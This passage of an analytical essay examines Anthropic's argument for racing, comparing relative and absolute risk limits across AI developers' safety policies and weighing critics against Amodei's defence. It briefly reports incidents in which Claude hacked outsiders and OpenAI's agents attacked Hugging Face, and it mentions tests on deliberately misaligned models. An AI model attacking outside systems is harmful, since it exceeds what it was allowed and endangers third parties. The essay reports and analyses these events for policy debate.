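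| March 2024 | Claude 3 sets new industry benchmarks | Launch announcement | Published text and conduct |
| 2024 | No policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art | Anthropic's answer to an enquirer | Private reply, as the enquirer reported it |
| June 2026 | Pausing alone mostly hands the lead to others | *When AI builds itself* | Published text |
| September 2026 | The industry must slow down, mostly by acting together | Amodei | Published text |
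| September 2026 | Release of Opus 5.5 soon after the call to slow down | Business Today | Conduct |
| Autumn 2026 | Safety is impossible from second place | Calvin's list of complaints | Company comment, as Calvin reported it |
| October 2026 | The strategy works far better at the frontier | Amodei's reply to Calvin | Public statement |
| October 2026 | No pacing alone beyond evaluators; AI that improves AI is central to the business | Mowshowitz | One reader's account of a legal filing |
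| November 2026 | Being ahead also speeds up the field; some small delays taken alone | Amodei | Published text and conduct |

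## What happens to the limit of acceptable risk when developers compare themselves with rivals?

Many of Anthropic's promises now depend on what other companies do, though Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible does not. Promises that depend on rivals set a relative limit on risk, whereas an absolute limit depends on the harm a developer's own system could cause. A restaurant has an absolute limit if it throws away any chicken warmer than 8 degrees, and a relative one if it keeps its chicken no warmer than the restaurant next door does. If every restaurant on the street follows the relative rule, all their fridges can warm up together without anyone breaking it.

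### How the lesser evil becomes acceptable

Suppose a company has promised not to build any model with more than a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its next model would have a 3 percent chance. The absolute limit requires it to stop. But under the racing argument, the company should consider who would lead instead. If stopping hands the lead to a rival whose model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, building the 3 percent model is the less dangerous choice.

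Let *r* be the risk from the company's own model, *q* the risk from the rival's, and *h* the chance that stopping hands the rival the lead. If nobody dangerous takes over otherwise, continuing looks better whenever

*r* < *h* × *q*

When the rival's risk, *q*, is 5 percent and the rival is certain to take over, the company can accept any risk below 5 percent. If the rival has only an even chance of taking over, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent and the company should stop. The calculation no longer uses the original 2 percent limit, so if the rival's risk were 30 percent and it were certain to take over, the company could justify a risk of 25 percent.

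This comparison works only if one model would take the other's place. If the rival builds its model anyway and either one could cause a catastrophe, continuing raises the total risk from 5 percent to about 7.9 percent (1 − 0.97 × 0.95). The lesser-evil argument therefore fits a race with one winner much better than an industry in which several companies run dangerous models at once.

The rival can make the same calculation. People tend to trust their own precautions more than other people's, so each company might put its own risk at 3 percent and the other's at 5 percent. Both would then continue, each believing it was the safer of the two.

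### The pause pledge and its removal

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing both development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that pledge. It describes the company's earlier commitment as one to reduce absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

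*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the policy change, points out that Anthropic had warned it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The writer concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which included delaying AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as containing an unstated exception for when rivals weren't delaying.

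The old limit was therefore absolute only until Anthropic changed it. It was still useful, because the company would have had to revise its policy publicly before crossing the limit. Now it can continue in the same circumstances without revising the policy.

Jared Kaplan applied the racing argument to a safety policy when he told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. He also argued that the policy change renewed Anthropic's commitment to safety, since one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer if everyone else carried on. Tech Trenches recounts this in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* and accepts his logic, but finds it worrying that a sincere commitment didn't survive once it became a disadvantage.

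Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen. The old policy may also have had problems besides competition. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it liked. If they had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment, but would not automatically have had to pause. Still, a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold has a practical reason to replace it, whatever its rivals are doing.

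### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Ability of the model | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What the industry should be able to argue | Does Anthropic expect to meet this alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present safeguards | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
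| Helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Apply those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same, even against well-resourced teams | Not stated |
| Could carry out serious sabotage | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Models won't make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automates the work of large research teams | Security projects, close monitoring, alignment tests and outside review | States, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe | No guarantee about AI this advanced |

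The industry recommendations are still absolute limits. Anthropic will use them to guide its work and its lobbying, but it no longer promises to follow them if other developers don't. Its own plans mostly list precautions, and a company could take all of them and still have a model too dangerous to build. Its promises are weakest for automated research, which Anthropic thinks could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

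### When a lead brings the old limit back

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

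Anthropic doesn't define "significant". If its lead is *L* months and any lead shorter than *S* months is insignificant, the longest delay this promise can require is *L* − *S*. With a two-month threshold, a five-month lead could require a delay of up to three months, while a seven-week lead, which is typical of recent models, would require none. Amodei thinks another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but this promise wouldn't require even a one-year delay unless Anthropic's lead were well over a year.

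Anthropic will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. Suppose five competitors are close behind, and four can make such arguments but the fifth can't. Neither promise then applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and one competitor falls short. The racing argument is usually about this situation. Anthropic changed its policy because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace, but under these terms a single careless developer close behind releases it from both promises.

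Comparison can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contained an assurance that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when these promises don't apply. Its postponed training run shows that this assurance can affect what the company does. But every company is free to pause, so the assurance gives outsiders little to hold Anthropic to. When Anthropic first clarified in April that it remained free to pause, it said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

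Anthropic has also revised the definition of "highly capable", on which both promises to delay depend. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81. AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't count.

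METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier sounds close to this threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline. The stricter definition may well describe the danger better, but it also means Anthropic could get a lot of help from AI in building its next model before either promise applied.

The policy is stricter about candour. If Anthropic believes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly by the risks others pose, it must publish a report explaining how its competitors compare and how that affected its decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic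 to rely on such comparisons without disclosing them, but they don't set a level of risk above which it must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

### Deadlines that models don't have to wait for

The Frontier Safety Roadmaps mainly require Anthropic to publish goals and report on them. The company calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises only to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

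In May 2026, Anthropic's roadmap page listed goals that included better internal testing of its safeguards and detailed records of its critical AI development work, both by January 2027. The company had completed two earlier goals. It had also decided not to set a new goal on data retention, and had moved one security research deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free people for more urgent improvements. It explained both changes, as it had promised, and the explanations are reasonable.

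The larger weakness is that the goals have calendar dates. Under the old policy, a more capable model had to wait for its safeguards. Anthropic now thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, but its broadest programme of security improvements isn't due until July of that year. If the capability comes first, the roadmap doesn't require Anthropic to hold the model back. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that merely "documents it". That complaint overlooks Anthropic's promises to delay when it is ahead, but it describes the roadmap fairly.

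### Five tolerable risks

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

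This is stricter than Anthropic's later change in one way, because OpenAI can't relax its requirements until a rival has released something dangerous. After that, though, OpenAI only has to be safer than that rival, which may be a very low standard. Google DeepMind's policy also lets a comparison with competitors count in favour of release, so each of these developers can cite the others to justify its own decisions.

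The condition about overall risk sounds reassuring, but a risk that looks small for each company can be large for everyone. Suppose five developers each add a 1 percent chance of disaster, and each considers that tolerable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

No developer has crossed its own limit, but the public faces nearly five times the risk that any of them would accept from itself. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, each would have to stay at about 0.2 percent. If each developer's 1 percent is an annual risk, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 40 percent.

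Each developer can also truthfully say that the others would still impose a risk of 3.9 percent if it left. Anthropic describes its version of this reasoning as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each of the five can consider the risk from the other four unavoidable, although the five together create all of it.

The risks may not be independent, since frontier developers use similar methods. If all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is only 1 percent. But then no single developer could reduce the risk by leaving, so all five would have an excuse to continue.

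Every developer in this example still has an absolute limit. A relative limit might not set the level of risk at all. If each of five developers promises to be no more dangerous than the average of the other four, they all keep the promise whether each poses a 1 percent risk or a 10 percent risk. At 10 percent each, the total risk is about 41 percent.

Whether the limit rises or falls depends on the margin developers set relative to their rivals. If every developer allows each new model to be a tenth more dangerous than the average rival's last one, their individual risks nearly double in seven generations. If they all require it to be a tenth safer, their risks fall by about half over the same period. That would be a successful race to the top, so comparison isn't harmful in itself. But a company that only has to be safer than its most careless rival can let its standards fall a long way.

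### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public, rather than companies, should set risk thresholds through democratic institutions. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. In their view, technologists have used talk of an arms race and of existential risk to loosen risk thresholds.

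The main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought measuring a risk was a scientific task, but deciding how much risk to accept depended on public values. He believed experts in a democracy should supply the measurements and leave that decision to others, and he considered it a sign of autocracy if they made it themselves.

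Starr worked during a nuclear arms race, but he based his proposed limits for nuclear power on the risks of ordinary life, not on a comparison with Soviet reactors. He suggested an upper bound equal to the routine risks people accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

If the disaster in the five-developer example killed everyone and the 1 percent risk were annual, each developer would impose 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, which is a hundred times Starr's upper bound.

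Khlaaf and Myers West also think the arms-race argument is self-defeating. Technologists who want to keep democracies ahead are adopting what Starr considered an autocratic way of making decisions. If lower standards allow unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure, adversaries may also have new weaknesses to exploit.

Their argument fits Anthropic imperfectly, because they write mainly about military uses and critical infrastructure and regard the existential risks that motivate Anthropic as speculative. They would also have reason to object to the 2023 pledge, because Anthropic chose that limit too. So their argument supports taking the choice of limit away from companies more than it supports restoring the old policy. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes in version 3.0 that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether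 those arguments are good enough.

Public control wouldn't guarantee an absolute limit, however. During the Cold War, the American government regulated reactors, but it also considered the size of the Soviet arsenal when deciding how many warheads to build. A government that fears losing to China might accept more risk from AI than a careful company would. It would still have a better claim than the company to accept that risk on its citizens' behalf, but not on behalf of people in other countries.

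### The case for an honest relative limit

Anthropic's strongest defence is that a pause by one company might not lower anyone's risk. In the five-developer example, if one leaves and the others don't change, the total risk falls from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. But the others might take its customers, move faster and become more dangerous. If the risk from each of the remaining four rises from 1 to 1.25 percent, the total returns to 4.9 percent.

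A rise of a quarter is a lot to attribute to one company's absence. The defence is stronger if the company that leaves is unusually careful. If its own risk was only 0.5 percent, the rivals' risks need to rise by only about an eighth to cancel the benefit of its leaving. This could happen if the careful company had been restraining its rivals. But the company would have to show that, and nobody has measured that influence well.

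Defenders can also say that an honest relative limit is better than an absolute one that nobody would keep. A government may put off making a law because it believes a company will stop, and an employee may take a job for the same reason. If the company would carry on, it is better for both to know. By that standard, version 3.0 improves on a pledge that Anthropic no longer intended to honour.

But a promise that a company might break can still influence it. Breaking an explicit pledge is embarrassing, and staff who object can quote it. Anthropic also abandoned its pledge before finding out whether it could have kept it. It could instead have allowed comparisons with rivals up to a fixed ceiling of risk and ruled them out above it. For instance, a company might accept risks below 1 percent without comparison, accept risks between 1 and 3 percent only if stopping would make things worse, and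 refuse anything higher. The risks would be hard to estimate, but the company would at least have admitted that some are too large even if a rival would take them.

Tech Trenches makes a harsher criticism of Anthropic's offer in June to pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. It argues that Anthropic will never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one competitor will always refuse. That is too strong, since countries have kept arms treaties that depended on others doing the same. But Anthropic doesn't have to do anything under the offer until a pause can be verified and its competitors agree to one.

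Mowshowitz writes that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Meeting a relative limit can show only that a company is better than the alternatives. Whether its precautions are sufficient depends on the dangers of its own models, which don't shrink when a rival behaves worse.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This is the clearest absolute limit left in the company's public position, but he gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

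It is hard to think of an observation that would prove safe AI impossible, because even if every known safety method failed, researchers might later find one that works. The promise applies only if a company believes that AI *can't* be built safely. A company is more likely to find that it doesn't yet know how, or that its rivals won't leave it enough time, and it could carry on in either case.

The events of 2026 suggest that the threshold is high. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slower pace, not a halt. He admits that people understand very little of what happens inside the models. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't think it would be safe to let Claude build one new frontier model after another with no human involvement. He concludes that there might need to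 be limits on this way of building AI, but doesn't say where they should be.

His September proposals contain a better template for a trigger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before the model could advance or go on sale. A developer without that evidence would have to stop, even if it had no evidence that safety was impossible.

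Anthropic could attach a similar test to its own promise. It already plans to test its auditing methods on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. It could announce in advance that if its auditors missed the problem in, say, more than two of 20 such models, it would stop training more capable models until they did better. Failing the test wouldn't prove that safe AI was impossible, but a company that waited for such proof would probably never stop.

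## Is the argument a rationalization of drift?

A company that never finds a reason to stop may have a strategy that is right every time, or it may have chosen speed first and found its safety reasons afterwards. It is like a man who goes to the pub every evening and says he is keeping an eye on a friend who drinks too much. He may really care about the friend, but he also likes beer, and he always decides that the friend needs him there.

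The charge against Anthropic is that its need for customers, chips and new models would have made it hurry anyway, and that the racing argument mostly makes each step acceptable to staff and supporters who would otherwise object. The argument could still be true, and Anthropic's leaders could sincerely believe it, since people usually believe their own rationalizations. The charge matters because hardly anyone can measure the gains and harms of racing, so outsiders have to rely partly on Anthropic's judgement of them. That judgement is worth little if Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

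Anthropic's founders wanted frontier models for safety research before they had anything to sell, and they withheld the first Claude, probably at great expense. The charge of rationalization is more plausible for later steps, when the company had customers to lose. In February 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. A week later, the company dropped its pledge to pause.

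### Accepting a little more damage each time

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how careful people can drift without bad faith. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch. They cut nearly twice as much out of some test rings, found that these still sealed, and concluded that damage on that scale was acceptable. When later flights came back with similar damage, it looked normal. In 1985 gas burned through one ring and damaged the backup behind it, but the flights continued after further analysis. In January 1986 a joint failed on *Challenger*, killing all seven crew members.

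Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers measured the damage, wrote reports and followed the procedures, and each decision was reasonable given the one before. But the limit they accepted had moved from no damage to as much damage as a test ring had survived.

In Vaughan's account, a shuttle engineer who wanted to fly had to argue that the damage was harmless, and this was one of the few points at which somebody could have objected. The racing argument removes that point, because a developer who accepts it can admit that a step is dangerous and take it anyway on the grounds that falling behind might be worse.

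### Critics who describe drift

One critic wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had drifted toward racing. He cited the assurances that Moskovitz and Gwern remembered, and added that another early investor, Nishad Singh, got the same impression. He argued that nobody could enforce these assurances, and that even some people at Anthropic didn't know how much power its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had. People familiar with the leaders' thinking told him that breaches of the scaling policy hardly mattered, because the leaders didn't base their decisions on its wording.

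He also quotes a message from Amodei about raising money in the Gulf. Amodei worried that the hope of further investment would give these investors some "soft power" over the company. He proposed to see how much it could raise without concessions, and then "hold firm if they ask". He may well have meant it, but each new investment makes the next refusal harder.

The same critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of deliberately misleading people, which is a different charge because it requires intent. Others replied that leaders sometimes change their minds, and that a gap between early and late statements doesn't show whether anyone was deceitful. One pointed out that Anthropic is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest, so a conspiracy would be hard to maintain there. This is a good reply to the charge of deceit, but a weak one to the charge of drift, because drift doesn't require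 secrecy and people who would resign over a sudden betrayal can get used to a gradual one.

Calvin's nine complaints fit the idea of drift well, because many of the actions they describe look defensible individually. Besides the spending on chips and the weaker safety policy, the complaints cover a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Another complaint concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices. Calvin thinks the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it enormously hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

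Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill didn't contain everything the company wanted. He thought a court should be able to block a model as quickly as it can deal with an urgent workplace hazard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. He wants the government to block the model before arguing about it, and he thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. The company therefore changed its position within about six weeks, though only after the draft had leaked.

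Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei has a conscience but thinks that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". That is a claim about drift, but his main complaint is about authority. He thinks a company shouldn't design its own regulation, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn far less than the company's own staff, whose entry-level pay he puts at around $400,000, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Associated Press similarly suspected both companies of trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

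Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei asked for government power to block models, and in the September essay he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. But until a legislature acts, the evaluators work at Anthropic with the company's permission, and a law wouldn't by itself solve the problem of their pay.

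### Critics who accuse Anthropic of something else

Another critic argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been speeding up AI development since their years at OpenAI, where they scaled up the GPT models and justified this on safety grounds. If he is right, the fault was in the original plan, and they had no careful practice to drift from. He also describes a later shift, from internal research and cautious demonstrations toward commercial and military work. He believes nobody can control artificial general intelligence well enough to stay safe, so no safety research could make up for the lost time.

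An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, and disagreed with him about whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. They were unlikely to settle the second question by arguing about Anthropic, because the answer depends on how hard it is to control AI. If control is impossible, every week of acceleration is a pure loss, but if it is only difficult, a few weeks might be worth accepting for better research.

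Shapira accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making an unsolved problem look manageable. He accepts that its employees are worried, but he thinks this makes the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it keeps building. His complaint would apply even if Anthropic's standards had never slipped. Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem but needed a different approach to government. He also thought it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence, so he was defending the company more than the race.

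In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to win favourable regulation. Albergotti, who reported both charges, thinks the company's leaders really are afraid. Anthropic could hardly understate and exaggerate the danger to the same person, but it might reassure recruits while alarming regulators.

The columnist in Mint calls Anthropic's reasoning unfalsifiable and circular, and says that under it "nothing can make it stop". If rivals are careless, Anthropic has to stay ahead of them, and if they are becoming more careful, its influence is working and it should carry on. This is a flaw in the reasoning rather than a case of drift, but people who reason this way would have trouble noticing that they had drifted. In September, the columnist complained that Anthropic wasn't slowing down. It did slow down a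 little in November, so events can affect its speed, but it is harder to name one that has made it less keen to be in front.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He was accusing them of recklessness, a charge that doesn't depend on how the companies behaved in the past. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

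Infobae observed that Amodei's essay four days later repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only in how to respond. Coxon left, while Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outsiders watch and made most of any slowdown conditional on other companies. Unlike Coxon, Amodei thinks the race is more dangerous without a careful company in it.

### Amodei's defence

In October, Amodei answered Calvin with a list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and harmed it commercially:

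- It supported SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It blocks so many biology questions, in order to prevent help with weapons, that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules.
- It delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models.
- Amodei called for a government power to block releases.
- It took a public stand in its clash with the Pentagon in February 2026.
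- It supported export controls that important business partners oppose.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries.
- It published long, detailed reports on the risks of its models.
- It made a 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

Press reports confirm some of this and describe two fights that a company would have avoided if it always put sales first. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and that Sacks attacked it for doing so. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a bitter fight over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

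Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better: the letter to Congress, the comment about second place and the draft bill. He defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary flexibility. Most importantly, he argued that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized follows from a strategy the company has held for many years. If so, this is a good reply, because a company carrying out a long-standing plan isn't drifting. Buying chips would be part of that plan. But in 2022 the plan was to stay near the front without racing ahead, so the reply explains the recent purchases better than it explains the whole history.

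In his November essay, Amodei explains why he thinks a careful person should build AI at all. He rejects the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how developers and governments behave, so a careful developer can improve them. This view is plausible, and it explains why he doesn't see Anthropic's work as a gamble in Coxon's sense. It is also what someone would need to believe to keep building, and it leaves open how much one company can improve the odds.

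The list of costly choices is strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put money first, but much weaker evidence that it is willing to slow down. Of the nine items, only the Mythos delay held back a frontier model, and none postponed the training of the next one. A company can give up customers, government contracts and some of its stock while developing models just as fast.

### Four tests

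Outsiders can't see into anyone's motives, but a sound strategy and a rationalization should leave different records.

| Test | What a sound strategy would produce | What a rationalization would produce | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company state its limits in advance? | Early limits that it keeps when they become inconvenient | Vague limits, or limits that it rewrites as it approaches them | Failed |
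| Does the conclusion survive when its premises change? | A conclusion that changes too | The same conclusion with new premises | Undecided |
| Does the company accept costs before rivals catch up? | Sacrifices while they still hurt | Delays only when waiting is cheap | Met |
| Does the conduct stop when its reason lapses? | A prompt stop | The same conduct for a different reason | Undecided |

Anthropic stated a limit in advance, but it removed the pledge to pause when it was finding it harder to show that its models were below one of its thresholds. The change broke no rule, but that doesn't rule out drift, since the shuttle engineers also followed their rules. Anthropic still promises to stop if nobody can build AI safely, but it has no test for deciding when that is the case.

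Some of Anthropic's staff have set limits for themselves. The employee who joined in 2021 wrote down, before joining, some events that would be grounds for quitting, and resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. One of these events is a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy. Another person asked what could count as a violation if removing the pledge to pause didn't. That question is hard to answer because the company can change the policy, which also changes any personal limit that refers to it.

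The premises of the racing argument have changed a good deal. Research access was a reason to hurry in 2023, but by September 2026 it had become a reason to slow down. Amodei changed his conclusion accordingly, and in an essay that month he called on the industry to slow down. Someone who only wanted excuses for speed would be unlikely to have done that.

Amodei's conclusion about Anthropic's position stayed the same. A month after that essay, he defended the company's place at the frontier by citing its influence over rivals. This isn't necessarily suspicious, since a belief can have several good reasons behind it, and Altman's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators was new evidence of influence. But if that influence had proved weak, Amodei could still have cited the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. A conclusion backed by several reasons is hard to refute, whether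 or not it is sound, unless its holder says in advance which reasons are essential. Amodei hasn't done that, so this test remains undecided.

Anthropic has made real sacrifices before its rivals caught up. It held Mythos-class models back for weeks before OpenAI sold anything comparable, and it backed SB 53 when no other major developer would. It also delayed training in November, when it had little or no lead to spare. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported Amodei's statement that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so it seems to have used the time. But Global News saw the company's 14-day limit on internal use, which is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends, as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic meets the test, though its sacrifices so far have all left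 it at or near the front.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known example of someone who stopped when his reason for acting no longer held. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their programme. In an essay four decades later, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to see the test before they debated its use. Others had come to think it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Hardly any of them were wicked, but they kept working after their original reason had gone.

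Anthropic's main reason for racing is that less careful developers would otherwise lead. That reason still holds, so nobody can yet say whether the company would stop if it didn't. Some of its smaller reasons have lapsed, however, and Anthropic seems quicker to act when it loses a reason for restraint than when it loses a reason for speed. It withheld Claude to avoid starting a race, then released it within four months of ChatGPT starting one. It also dropped its pledge to pause when rivals didn't adopt similar ones. But when Amodei published an essay concluding that existing models already gave researchers plenty to study, Anthropic released a better model ten days later. It had presumably finished training that model before the essay appeared, and one release proves little.

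The November delay is only a brief exception to this pattern. A better test would come if Anthropic's rivals accepted its offer of a pause that outsiders can verify. Anthropic's main reason for racing would then disappear, much as Rotblat's did, and it would have to stop racing or find another reason.
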